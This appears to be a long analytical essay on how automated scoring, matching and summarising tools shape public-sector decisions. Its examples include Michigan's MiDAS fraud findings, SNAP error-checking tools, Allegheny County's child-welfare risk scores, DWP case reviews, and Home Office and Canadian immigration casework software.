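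The 93% error rate usually given for MiDAS comes from a 2016 review by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and the US Department of Labor, although Michigan Advance attributes it to the state's Auditor General. They examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The review covered only cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

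A fuller official review gives a lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
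| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators caught some of the errors, but not how many, because the computer may have sent them stronger cases. The human check was still poor, since 44% of its fraud findings were wrong. In the agency's interim figures, 72% of the first 6,872 findings reversed in cases with staff involvement had relied on averaged quarterly wages. This partly explains the errors, because an investigator who looked at the same average would probably reach the same wrong answer.

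Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have been overpaid. The state said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits to which they were not entitled, but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and its procedure makes the statement hard to verify. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wage figures, which many were reluctant to do. Without those figures, the agency could not know whether it had overpaid the claimant.

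WKAR (2017) reported that Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people and said it was refunding $20.8 million. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that a $20 million settlement over false accusations against about 3,000 people became final in 2024, and that more than 1,000 of the accused had declared bankruptcy.

Since August 2015 staff have had to make every fraud finding, but a flag can still harm claimants before staff reach a decision. According to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were no doubt fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting for payment.

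### Why honest people's records disagree

Both agencies compared records that different organisations had made for different purposes. The most damaging mismatch was in the periods the records covered, because an annual or quarterly total does not show when within that period someone earned the money.

Records can also use different definitions. Robodebt's software mishandled certain allowances and payments, so two correct entries could appear to conflict. MiDAS treated overpayment as fraud, although a claimant can be overpaid because she misread a form or the agency made a mistake.

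Software can make errors when matching entries that may refer to the same person or employer. In Douglas County, strict matching could make a family look safer by missing its past records, but a missed match in Robodebt could add income that the person never earned. Suppose a man declares A$900 from "Harbour Café" and the tax office has A$900 from "HC Hospitality Pty Ltd", the company that owns it. Software that does not match the two names may treat them as separate jobs and calculate his income as A$1,800. A stricter matching rule is therefore not always safer for the person concerned.

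Even a fairly accurate match will flag mostly honest people if few claimants are dishonest. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom are hiding income, and the match flags 90% of those, or 1,800 people. If it also flags 10% of the 98,000 honest claimants, because they changed jobs or their employer trades under another name, that adds 9,800 people. About 84% of those flagged would then have done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, but the Royal Commission found, in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that welfare fraud in Australia was tiny.

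Matching is still useful. In the invented example, a flagged person is almost eight times as likely as the average claimant to be hiding income, which is a good reason to look at her file. Someone then has to find out what caused the mismatch, which is the expensive part. The Contrarian's opinion article *The Algorithm Said No* says that a 1988 US law bars agencies from cutting off benefits because of a computer match until they have verified it and let the person respond. The article also argues that the law is rarely enforced.

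### AI checks on food stamps

US states now have a strong financial reason to look for discrepancies in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), commonly called food stamps. The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* explains that from October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will generally have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. A state that issues $3 billion in food stamps a year could therefore owe up to $450 million, far more than the price of a million-dollar software contract.

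Rebecca Plevin, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, investigated these contracts for Proof News, and Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* summarizes her main findings. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a tool from the software company SAS that scores potential errors by risk, so that staff can start with the cases most likely to be wrong. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same tool and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning.

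Michigan uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with written rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had checked 17,500 cases in three months, far more than staff could check by hand. He said about 1,500 of those checks found potential payment errors, totaling more than $150,000.

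Officials have a reasonable case for checking before payment. If the tool finds a mistake in time, the family gets the right amount and does not face a demand for repayment years later, as people did under Robodebt. Michigan says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, and SAS reports that the system helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months.

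These figures do not show how well the tools work. A potential error is only a flag, and Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. Marketplace, introducing an interview with Plevin, called the systems "untested". Any private tests by the states have not settled the question for outsiders. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has requested records of inaccurate or fabricated output. Its lawyers want to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people whose first language is not English. Michigan could find out by having experienced staff work out the correct payment in a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's flags, then comparing their results with the flags.

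The penalties also depend on a payment error rate that excludes wrongful denials, which the government measures separately. A caseworker who sees a doubtful flag can therefore protect the state's budget by asking for more documents or refusing the application, and a state could lower its error rate while more eligible people go without food aid.

The tools can also reproduce errors in the underlying files. Michigan's eligibility system, Bridges, handles both food stamps and Medicaid. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026) found that Bridges had wrongly denied disabled people full Medicaid coverage. The state said it knew of no systemic problem, and Deloitte, the contractor that operates the system, said it had found no fault causing routine denials. If a Bridges file is wrong and an applicant's payslip is right, an AI reader may help staff correct the file or lead them to question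 the applicant.

Knezek told the senators that MiCARA could target the cases "most likely for fraud". But the error rate the state is trying to reduce does not measure fraud, and MiDAS's central mistake was to treat discrepancies as fraud. Michigan's present tool leaves caseworkers to decide whether a discrepancy is fraud, so its safety depends on whether they have the time and evidence to find out why two records disagree.

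## How scores become queues, thresholds and levels of scrutiny

How much time staff have for a case depends partly on where the agency sets its thresholds. A predictive tool produces a probability, such as 0.13. Someone then has to decide how to present it, which value triggers action and what that action should be, such as visiting a family or checking a payslip. These choices can matter as much to a family as the model itself.

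### From probability to score in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates a probability for each child on a referral. To turn probabilities into scores, the developers ranked the past records they had set aside for testing the model and divided them into 20 equal groups. A child scores 20 if her probability would have put her in the top 5% of those records, 19 if in the next 5%, and so on.

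The score is therefore a rank. A child who scores 20 is not twice as likely to enter foster care as one who scores 10, and the step from 19 to 20 may cover a much wider range of probabilities than the step from 9 to 10. The score also ranks today's children against children referred several years ago, so if the county now receives more referrals about families with long histories, more than 5% of children will score 20.

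The first version's placement and re-referral models each scored every child. A referral about three children therefore produced six scores, and the screener saw only the highest, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A separate rule used only the placement scores. If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Two referrals could both show a 19 but fall under different rules if one had a placement score of 19 and the other had a re-referral score of 19 but no placement score of 18 or more.

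Showing the highest score pushes households up the scale. About 15% of the children in the test records score 18 or more, since that range covers three of the 20 groups. If the scores of three siblings were independent, the chance that at least one of them reached 18 would be:

1 − 0.85³ = 39%

Siblings share much of their family history, so their scores tend to be similar and the true figure is lower. But it is still above 15%, so a screener would be wrong to read "18" as "among the riskiest 15% of households".

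The county had reason to choose the highest score, since its staff must assess every child on a referral and it called their choice of which child to record as the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". Averaging the scores could obscure the danger to a baby referred with three safe teenagers.

### What the audit found in these choices

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, treats such choices as policy decisions made without policy debate. It gives the example of a call about a five-year-old whose siblings are 10 and 15. The three children score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The county could show the screener all three scores, only the five-year-old's score, only the highest score, or just the words "high risk". Under the county's rules, the 15-year-old's score makes this family high-risk.

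The auditors applied several of these options to referrals from 2010 to 2014. When each child had a separate score, Black and other children received most scores at similar rates. When each household had a single score, Black households moved up the scale much further than others. The county's current rules would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so family size doesn't explain the gap.

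Some of the gap comes from inputs that a family can never change. The version the auditors studied records whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, even if the charge was dropped. Someone had a jail record in 65% of referrals involving Black households and 40% of the others. The county uses the highest score in the household, so each additional person makes it more likely that an old record will count against everyone.

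Small differences in the inputs can also push a family over a threshold. The auditors found that, among people with otherwise identical records, scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services, enough to turn a 15 into an 18.

The auditors then rebuilt the model without the juvenile probation records. Its accuracy in ranking children removed from their homes above others fell from 73.9% to 73.7%. Removing the "ever in" variables instead had the same small effect. The models were almost equally accurate but would have flagged different families, so the county could not have chosen between them on accuracy alone.

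This is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the records were useless. The accuracy measure averages over all children, but those close to the threshold matter most here. A model could rank children almost as well overall and still miss some of those close to the threshold. The county did not respond to the auditors' two requests for comment.

### When a default replaces the number

With the second version, the county stopped showing screeners a score for many families. Under the county's rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), if the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead, and the software selects "screen in" by default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override either default,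 and the county says they do so regularly.

Until October 2019, the low-risk rule covered only scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least 12. The county then widened the rule by changing those two numbers, without changing how the model estimated risk.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compares screening in the 19 months before the county had any tool with screening after the wider low-risk rule took effect. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated the scores that children in the earlier period would have had. The comparison covers only referrals that the county may legally close, mostly about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, because state law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse.

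| Category | Screened in before any tool | Screened in under the later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low score | 36% | 27% |
| Medium score | 47% | 40% |
| High score | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated the two highest categories at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the rate rose by 31 percentage points in the high-risk group, which had a label and a default, and hardly changed in the high-score group, where screeners saw a high number but no default. This suggests that the default caused much of the increase. The comparison can't prove this, because more than three years separate the two periods, the pandemic began during the second, and the county also changed how it handled new reports about families with open cases. After adjusting for several such differences, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince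 still found a rise of 21 percentage points in the high-risk group and no clear change in the high-score group.

The threshold also helps to reconcile two findings about race that seem to conflict. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between Black and white children fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8, according to the county's summary. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did not, also found that the gap, adjusted for risk category and other differences, fell from 5.0 points to 3.4.

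In their unadjusted figures, the gap widened from about 7 points to 13, as the share of Black children whom the county screened in rose from 49% to 57% and the share of white children rose from 42% to 43%. Both results can be true. Screeners may now treat Black and white children with the same score more alike, while a rule that sends most high scorers to investigation reaches more Black families because more of them score high. Which gap matters depends on whether a high score signals as much danger for a Black child as for a white one, and the hospital and fatality data from Allegheny and Colorado leave that in doubt.

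### Ranking when there are too few places

A threshold of 18 does not limit how many families can cross it. Many agencies have a fixed number of places instead, and then a person's treatment depends on everyone else in the queue. Moon and Guha express this in two formulas. Let B be the number of places and nᵢ the number of people in class i. Under strict ranking, which fills the highest class first, each person's chance is:

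chance in class i = (B − number of people in all higher classes) ÷ nᵢ

If the result is above 1, the chance is 1, and if it is below 0, the chance is 0. Under fixed shares, each class has a weight wᵢ, and the chance, again with a maximum of 1, is:

chance in class i = (wᵢ ÷ sum of all weights) × B ÷ nᵢ

The rate for a social group equals the number of its members in each class multiplied by the chance in that class, added up across all classes and divided by the size of the group.

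Suppose 1,000 people apply for housing. The high class has 100 people, the middle class 300 and the low class 600. Group A has 60, 100 and 240 members in these classes, and group B has 40, 200 and 360. With 200 places and strict ranking, everyone in the high class gets a place, and the remaining 100 places give the middle class a one in three chance. The rates are:

- group A: (60 + 100 × ⅓) ÷ 400 = 23.3%
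- group B: (40 + 200 × ⅓) ÷ 600 = 17.8%

If the number of places is cut to 80, all of them go to the high class, where each person has an 80% chance of getting one. The overall rates fall to 12% for group A and 5.3% for group B. The cut therefore raises group A's likelihood of getting a place from 1.3 to 2.25 times that of group B, even though nobody's score has changed and the tool treats everyone in a class alike.

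An official who looks only at percentage points could miss this, because the gap has grown only from 5.6 to 6.7 points. The ratio rises because group B relied on the middle class, which now gets no places. It then stays at 2.25 however few places remain, since both groups' chances shrink in proportion. This maximum is higher when group B has fewer members in the high class, which is how the ratio can grow without limit in Moon and Guha's analysis.

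Fixed shares behave differently. If the high, middle and low classes get 50%, 30% and 20% of the places, the comparison is:

| Places | Method | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Strict ranking | 23.3% | 17.8% | 1.31 |
| 200 | Fixed shares | 24.0% | 17.3% | 1.38 |
| 80 | Strict ranking | 12.0% | 5.3% | 2.25 |
| 80 | Fixed shares | 9.6% | 6.9% | 1.38 |

Fixed shares produce a slightly larger gap than strict ranking when there are 200 places, and a much smaller one when there are 80. But with 80 places, fixed shares house only 40 of the 100 people in the high class, while strict ranking houses 80. If those people are sleeping outside in winter, leaving 40 more of them without housing is a serious harm to accept for a better ratio.

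Moon and Guha tried both methods on shelter figures from a large North American city, assuming that the city gives families priority over single adults and can house 5% of the people in its shelters. Refugees were more likely than other residents to be in families. Under strict ranking, their chance of housing would be 26% higher than other people's, and giving families 70% of the weight would reduce the gap to 13%. The city would not necessarily be treating anyone unfairly, because families may well need housing more. But a person who isn't a refugee and has waited for months may see only that refugees are getting housed first.

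### Reviews that find nothing wrong

A high place in a queue benefits people waiting for housing but burdens people in line for scrutiny, some of whom have done nothing wrong.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, through Targeted Case Reviews. According to DWP (2022), staff at the start of the programme reviewed claims picked at random, then claims picked by risk rules. The department planned to compare how many claims were wrong in each set, and how much money was involved, to find "the most lucrative".

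Most reviews find no mistake and so put people with correct claims through a check. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that staff found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25, fewer than the department had expected. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* gives a similar figure, 21%, from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School.

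The programme nevertheless saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11% more than the department had forecast. Recovering one large overpayment can cover the cost of many reviews that find nothing, so a department that counts only its own money may accept a low success rate despite the burden on claimants. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, warned that the reviews would create distress and paperwork for people who are often vulnerable. Millions of claimants will go through a review in the coming years, according to Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*.

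The 21% figure alone can't show whether the department selects claims well. The selection would be useful if random reviews found errors in 8% of claims, but nearly worthless if they found errors in 20%. The department's original plan to test random cases alongside targeted ones was therefore good and would be worth repeating whenever the selection method changes.

That method may soon change. In November 2026 IBTimes UK reported that DWP was testing a machine learning model to help choose claims for review. If the model raised the success rate to 30%, staff could find the same 210 errors with 700 reviews, and would check 490 people with correct claims instead of 790. But the department might prefer to keep doing 1,000 reviews to recover more money, and staff would then still check 700 people with correct claims.

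The average could also improve while some groups fare worse. The Administrative Fairness Lab says the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Different flagging rates don't prove that a tool is unfair, because some groups may have more complicated claims and so more errors. It helps to compare how often the flags for each group turn out to be right. If reviewers found errors in 25% of flagged claims generally but only 15% of those from disabled people, the tool would probably be flagging disabled people on weaker evidence.

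In October 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, what proportion were upheld, and how both figures differed by protected characteristic, such as age or disability. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

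Because she used the word "directly", her answer would be consistent with a model picking a claim for review and a member of staff then suspecting fraud and referring it. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had counted one machine learning model in use and four more in development or testing. Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, had also raised concerns about the effect of such models on protected groups and vulnerable claimants, according to NEN's *DWP plans to overhaul employer support to 'Get Britain Working'*. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, calling on departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

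DWP says that staff will make every decision on a reviewed claim, that the test falls under its existing equality standards, and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs poorly. It keeps some of the selection criteria secret so that people cannot evade them. Evasion is a reasonable concern, but the department could still publish success rates by group, from which a fraudster would learn very little.

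### Visa streams and feedback

Sorting can also change the records that an agency later uses to judge whether it sorted well. The best-known British example is the Home Office's visa streaming tool, which graded applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Officers examined red applications more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that past refusals helped to justify suspicion of later applicants. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court ruled, and did not accept the allegations. Tomlinson and colleagues cite the episode as a warning to DWP.

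In an invented example of such a feedback loop, two countries each send 1,000 applicants a year, and 100 from each do not qualify. In the first year, officers give everyone the same scrutiny and catch about half of the unqualified applicants. By chance, they catch 55 from the first country and 45 from the second. The agency concludes that the first country is riskier and grades its applicants red. Officers now catch 80 of the 100 unqualified applicants from that country. They spend less time on the second country's applicants and catch only 30.

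A chance difference of 10 has become a difference of 50, and the new figures seem to confirm the grading, so the agency will have no reason to correct the mistake. If it leaves its levels of scrutiny alone, officers will keep catching about 80 and 30 people a year, and the gap will not grow. If it responds to the new figures by moving more staff to the red stream, the gap will widen again. The example also assumes that officers refuse only people who do not qualify. If closer scrutiny leads to some wrongful refusals, those will also count as evidence of risk.

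Agencies can weaken the loop by giving a random sample of cases from every stream the same full examination, without telling officers which stream each case came from, and basing future grades on that sample. They can also keep the score from later decision-makers. Allegheny County hides it from investigators, so a high score cannot directly influence their decision to seek a child's removal. But a high score can still lead to an investigation, and the model is trained on removals. The ACLU auditors therefore doubted that later removals could fairly measure the tool's accuracy.

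The Home Office later introduced a replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which sorts visit visa applications by their likely complexity. "Complexity" sounds less accusatory than "risk", and there are good reasons to send difficult files to experienced staff. But the same loop can occur if an application counts as complex because officers have often refused similar ones.

Canada's IRCC also sorts visitor visa applications into three tiers by complexity. The software approves eligibility only in Tier 1, where an officer still checks for other grounds to keep the person out, such as a criminal record. The software can't refuse anyone, and IRCC says the lack of an automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse.

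This is an important safeguard, because the software's mistakes about eligibility can't lead to a refusal unless an officer agrees. But it also skews the records. Almost nobody in Tier 1 can fail on eligibility, since no officer assesses it, so Tier 1 applicants will look well chosen whether or not the rules are good. If developers use those approvals to update the rules, the software will learn partly from its own decisions.

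Sorting also changes the mix of applications that officers see. Suppose officers used to refuse 30 out of every 100 applications, and the software now approves the 40 easiest, all of which they would have accepted. If they judge the other 60 as before, they will still refuse 30, and their refusal rate will rise from 30% to 50%. A higher refusal rate in Tiers 2 and 3 is therefore not evidence that officers treat the tier as a hint. But an officer who refuses every second applicant may come to expect a reason for refusal in the next file, even if she was taught that the tier doesn't indicate one. IRCC could test for this by mixing some Tier 1 files in with the others, removing the tier labels, and checking whether officers approve them.

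## What the officer's screen shows, hides and makes easy

A tier label is only one thing on an officer's screen that can influence her decision. The people who design the screen also choose which facts she sees first, which take several clicks to find, what she has to type and what happens if she does nothing. Two offices could apply the same rules to the same files and still treat people differently because one office's screen makes it slower to disagree with the label.

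A caseworker might get 60 recommendations a day and need ten seconds to accept each one but two minutes to reject it. Rejecting 12 of them would take her 24 minutes. She will probably take the time to reject a recommendation that is plainly wrong, but when she is unsure and it is late in the afternoon, the two minutes may lead her to accept it. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the software, so warning her about its error rate may not help.

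A default has a similar effect, because it settles the case unless someone changes it. In Allegheny County, where only a supervisor can override a default, investigations rose most among families for whom the software had selected "screen in" by default.

### How IPIC presents a case

IPIC, the Home Office's rule-based tool for immigration enforcement, began as a pilot in 2016 and went live in 2018. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a complaint by the charity Privacy International, identifies six sets of rules in redacted manuals that the department has released. The rules cover, among other things, preparing people for removal from the UK, EU citizens refused settled status, people who have lost contact with the department, and the sharing of personal details with other public bodies. The inputs include nationality, criminal record, travel documents, markers of poor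 health and barriers to removal, such as a pending asylum claim.

Before a caseworker sees any files, a user with "manager" access decides which ones will reach her. In IPIC, "manager" refers to a user's software permissions, not seniority. The manager creates a work group, assigns caseworkers to it and picks the action it will deal with. According to the Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), the manager can then include or exclude people by age, nationality, region or the date they are due at a reporting centre. IPIC keeps adding people who meet these conditions and removing those who no longer do, until the manager stops it.

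The manager also chooses how IPIC ranks the cases, and a function called "Get Next" gives them to caseworkers in that order. A caseworker using it sees one person after another without seeing the pool they came from. Suppose a manager is filling a charter flight, a use the Home Office mentions in its equality assessment of the tool, and filters for one nationality. The caseworker may get 40 people from the same country in a row. If nobody has told her about the flight, she could conclude that people from that country break immigration rules unusually often.

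Each file has tabs for personal details, documents, reporting status, barriers, harm, family status and vulnerability. The first tab includes the person's name, date of birth, nationality and gender. The tabs make it quick to find a fact, but a fact on an unopened tab has no effect on the decision unless the caseworker already knows it. If a record of a suicide attempt appears only under "vulnerability", the caseworker can consider it only if they open that tab or already know about the attempt.

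The manual requires staff to check Atlas, the Home Office's main casework system, and any other departmental systems before they decide. This helps guard against a rule that uses incomplete or outdated data. But the recommended action is already on the screen when the check begins, and the caseworker's task is to judge "whether IPIC has appropriately recommended the individual". A caseworker asked that question may look for something that rules the action out, whereas one who started with the file and no recommendation would have to find reasons for taking it.

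The instructions also vary between sets of rules. Privacy International found that the guide for cases under the EU settlement scheme tells staff to review the data before changing a decision, but not before making the first one. The guide on digital reporting, which lets people on immigration bail report to the Home Office online, has instructions to check that the personal details are correct and to accept only appropriate recommendations. Staff may get fuller instructions in training or in general policy. Judging by the guides alone, though, a caseworker's review could involve quite different amounts of work depending on the set of rules.

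### Accept, reject or hold

The caseworker can accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. The choices require different entries and stay open to change for different periods:

| Choice in the returns module | What the caseworker enters | How long she can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Confirmation that she has recorded any updates in the main casework system | 5 days |
| Reject | At least one reason from a list, with an explanation, and updates to other systems where applicable | 20 days |
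| Hold | A reason from a list, with an explanation | No time limit |

Officers can accept a recommendation without explaining why the action is suitable. Privacy International calls features like this "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept with little scrutiny. It describes the text box for explaining a rejection as optional, although the manual lists filling it in as a step. Either way, rejecting takes at least one more choice than accepting. Holding a case also requires a reason, and the Home Office tells staff not to use holds routinely to manage their work.

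The Home Office says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this answer in its 2024 ruling. The digital reporting guide supports the last point, since it requires staff to set the person up for digital reporting themselves after accepting a recommendation.

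Rejecting a recommendation takes longer on the IPIC screen, but accepting one may create a longer task elsewhere, which a tired caseworker could see as a reason to reject. We can't tell from a manual which effect is stronger. The Home Office could measure how long each choice takes from start to finish, then vary the number of steps and see whether the acceptance rate changes.

Privacy International found the same time limits of 5 and 20 days in three other sets of rules, while decisions in settlement scheme cases stay open only until the next weekly batch arrives. The limit may be shorter for acceptances because an accepted case moves on to the next stage, where staff can still stop it. There is still a good case for giving staff at least as long to correct a mistaken acceptance as a mistaken rejection, because a mistaken acceptance may bring the person closer to detention or removal, while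 a mistaken rejection usually leaves them where they were.

Requiring caseworkers to explain a rejection also helps the Home Office find faults in the rules and the data, according to its manual. If caseworkers keep rejecting recommendations because a database lists expired travel documents as valid, the developers can fix the problem for everyone. Updating the other systems also helps stop IPIC from recommending the same person again.

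This feedback is incomplete, however. Suppose a rule makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Caseworkers notice 60 of the mistakes but accept 20 of them anyway because explaining the problem would take too long. The log then contains 40 rejections, so the error rate appears to be 4% when it is actually 10%. The log also omits people the rule should have recommended but didn't, because caseworkers had no recommendation to reject.

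The software records who accepted a case and when, but not how they reached the decision. The entry is the same whether the caseworker spent 20 minutes in Atlas or clicked straight through. Managers can download counts of each decision, with the reasons for rejections. An auditor can use these reports to judge whether the rejections were sensible, but has to reopen the files to judge the acceptances. The Home Office told Privacy International that it checks a random sample of data from a feature or rule each year. This could catch wrongly accepted cases if the people checking the sample work through the full file.

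Requiring a written reason for every acceptance would even out the effort, but it would take too much time. If a caseworker accepts 54 of her 60 daily recommendations and each reason takes a minute, she loses almost an hour a day and will soon be pasting in the same sentence. Requiring a reason for a random tenth of acceptances would take her about five minutes. She wouldn't know in advance which cases would need one, so she would have some incentive to look properly at all of them.

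### When the software supplies the reasons

A related Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, went further by filling in part of the form that recorded the outcome of a review. The department reviews every three months whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The tool, introduced in November 2022, gave each person a "harm score" and recommended whether to keep the tag.

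According to Privacy International, the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between May and August 2023, a period when it said it used the tool in every case. The Home Office says it dropped the tool that August because there was too little evidence of efficiency gains. Privacy International doubts that the Home Office stopped using the tool then, because a letter it sent to a law firm in May 2024 mentions an automated recommendation in a client's case.

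Pre-filled text acts as a default. An officer who agrees with it can leave it alone, but one who disagrees has to notice the relevant words, delete them and write her own. Someone who reads the form later may not be able to tell which parts the officer wrote. If the form includes a pre-filled statement that the wearer poses a high risk of harm, a lawyer could mistake it for the officer's conclusion when the officer had only failed to delete it.

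The US Social Security Administration's electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, was built for the state examiners who make the first decision on most claims for disability benefits. Examiners fill in fields that follow the legal test for disability, and the software assembles their entries into a written explanation of the decision, without scoring the claim or recommending an outcome.

The test has five questions. The examiner asks whether the claimant is earning more than a set amount, whether her condition is severe, and whether it matches or equals one on an official list. If those answers don't settle the claim, the examiner asks whether she can still do her previous work and, if not, whether she could do any other job.

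Required fields make it harder to skip a step. For example, a woman may have back pain and depression, neither of which would stop her working by itself. The law requires the examiner to consider their combined effect, which is easy to forget when the medical evidence is in two separate reports. A required field for the combined effect reminds the examiner at the right moment and gives the woman something specific to challenge if the answer is poor. Unlike IPIC, eCAT required an explanation whether the examiner allowed or denied the claim, so examiners could not save time by agreeing with a machine.

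But a form can only cover what its designers thought of. If the claimant's main problem is that her symptoms change from day to day, and no field covers that, the examiner has to fit it in somewhere or leave it out. The examiner can also make up her mind early and fill in the fields to match, and her explanation would look as orderly as if she had worked through the questions with an open mind. A complete form is therefore good evidence that the examiner addressed each question, but weaker evidence that the answers led her to the decision.

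### Chinook and the cost of a refusal

Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a tool built in Microsoft Excel, since 2018. It copies information from the main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can see many visa or permit applications on one screen, each in its own row. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no decisions. The department has also reported efficiency gains of 5% to 35%. Some of the gain comes from not having to wait for the slow case system to load each page.

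The layout can influence decisions without recommending anything. Age, savings and length of stay fit easily into a cell, but a four-page letter explaining why the applicant will return home does not. Rows also make it easy to compare applicants. Suppose a woman has C$9,000 in savings and plans a trip that will cost C$4,000. She can clearly afford it, but she may look poor in a spreadsheet where the people above and below her have C$30,000 each. Officers can open the original documents, and the department expects them to consider the whole application, but doing so means leaving the spreadsheet and losing some of the time it saves.

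Chinook also offers officers standard wording for refusals, such as a statement that the officer is not satisfied the applicant will leave Canada at the end of the stay. Immigration lawyers object that applicants in very different situations get almost identical reasons, which makes it hard to see whether anyone considered the individual. The department answers that an officer makes each decision and chooses the reasons that apply. Identical wording doesn't prove careless work, because thousands of applications may fail on the same legal ground, and a standard sentence can state that ground more accurately than one typed in a hurry.

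The lawyers' objection is stronger when it concerns effort. An officer has to justify a refusal but not an approval, so the time it took to write reasons once gave her a small incentive to approve doubtful applications. Chinook's standard wording reduces that incentive by saving her typing when she refuses someone. IPIC requires extra typing from an officer who declines to take action against someone. Both designs make the choice that is worse for the applicant or migrant easier, though this does not show that staff decide wrongly.

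An agency could keep standard wording for the legal ground and add one required field for the fact that decided the case. The woman learns very little from "I am not satisfied that you will leave Canada." If the refusal also included "Your bank statement shows that C$8,000 of your C$9,000 arrived last week," she would know what the officer noticed and could explain that she sold her car.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

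A language model that summarises a file affects an officer's attention more directly than any arrangement of tabs or rows, because it selects and words the facts. The Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation tool in May and June 2024, and again in September and October, in two offices chosen because they were available. The first round had 60 decision-makers with the tool and 15 without, and the second had 45 and 15. The two rounds covered 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

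The Home Office found that the tool saved officers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32% of the usual time, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without it and 49 with it. The exact saving is uncertain because participants recorded the information themselves and the offices weren't chosen to represent the whole service. Users generally liked the summaries. In a survey after the first round, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, though only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Only 26 people answered, so each person accounts for almost four percentage points.

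Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions for quality. They upheld similar proportions with and without the tool, and traced none of the faults they found to the summaries. This is reassuring, but officers in the pilot saw only the summaries left after specialists had removed the known bad ones. In normal use, most summaries reach officers without that check.

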